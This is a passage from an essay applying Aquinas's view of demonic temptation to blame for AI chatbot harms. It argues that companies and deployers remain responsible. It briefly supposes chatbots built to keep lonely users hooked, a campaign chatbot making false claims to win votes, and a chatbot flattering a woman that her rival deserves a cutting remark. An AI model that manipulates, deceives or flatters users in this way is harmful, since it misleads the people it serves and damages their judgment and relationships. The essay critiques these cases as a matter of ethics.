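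Aquinas never put all the blame on demons. He compared the devil to someone who dries wood that later burns, and the comparison would also fit some businesses. A company that designs a companion app to keep lonely people talking does much to create the conditions for later harm.

The comparison is fairer if the company takes the demon's place and the chatbot is only one of its means, like the images a demon stirs up. A company has aims, can find out what its product does to people, and can decide to change it. The fit is still imperfect, because a demon wants its victims to sin, while the people at a company may only want customers to keep paying and may not know what the chatbot is telling any one of them. Their fault will often be closer to negligence than to malice, but it can still be serious, because they were in a better position than anyone else to check.

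People who deploy AI are responsible too, and the Vatican holds that they remain accountable for the power they delegate to it. A campaign that tells a chatbot to win votes with whatever claims work best is responsible for any false claims it makes, even if nobody on the campaign's staff wrote them.

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about her old rival, it tells her the rival deserves the cutting remark, and she makes it. On Aquinas's principles she is to blame, though perhaps less so if the answer first made her angrier. The company shares the blame if it knew, or should have known, that its chatbot flatters people about their quarrels. Calling the chatbot a demon wouldn't change either judgment, but it might lead people to overlook the company.
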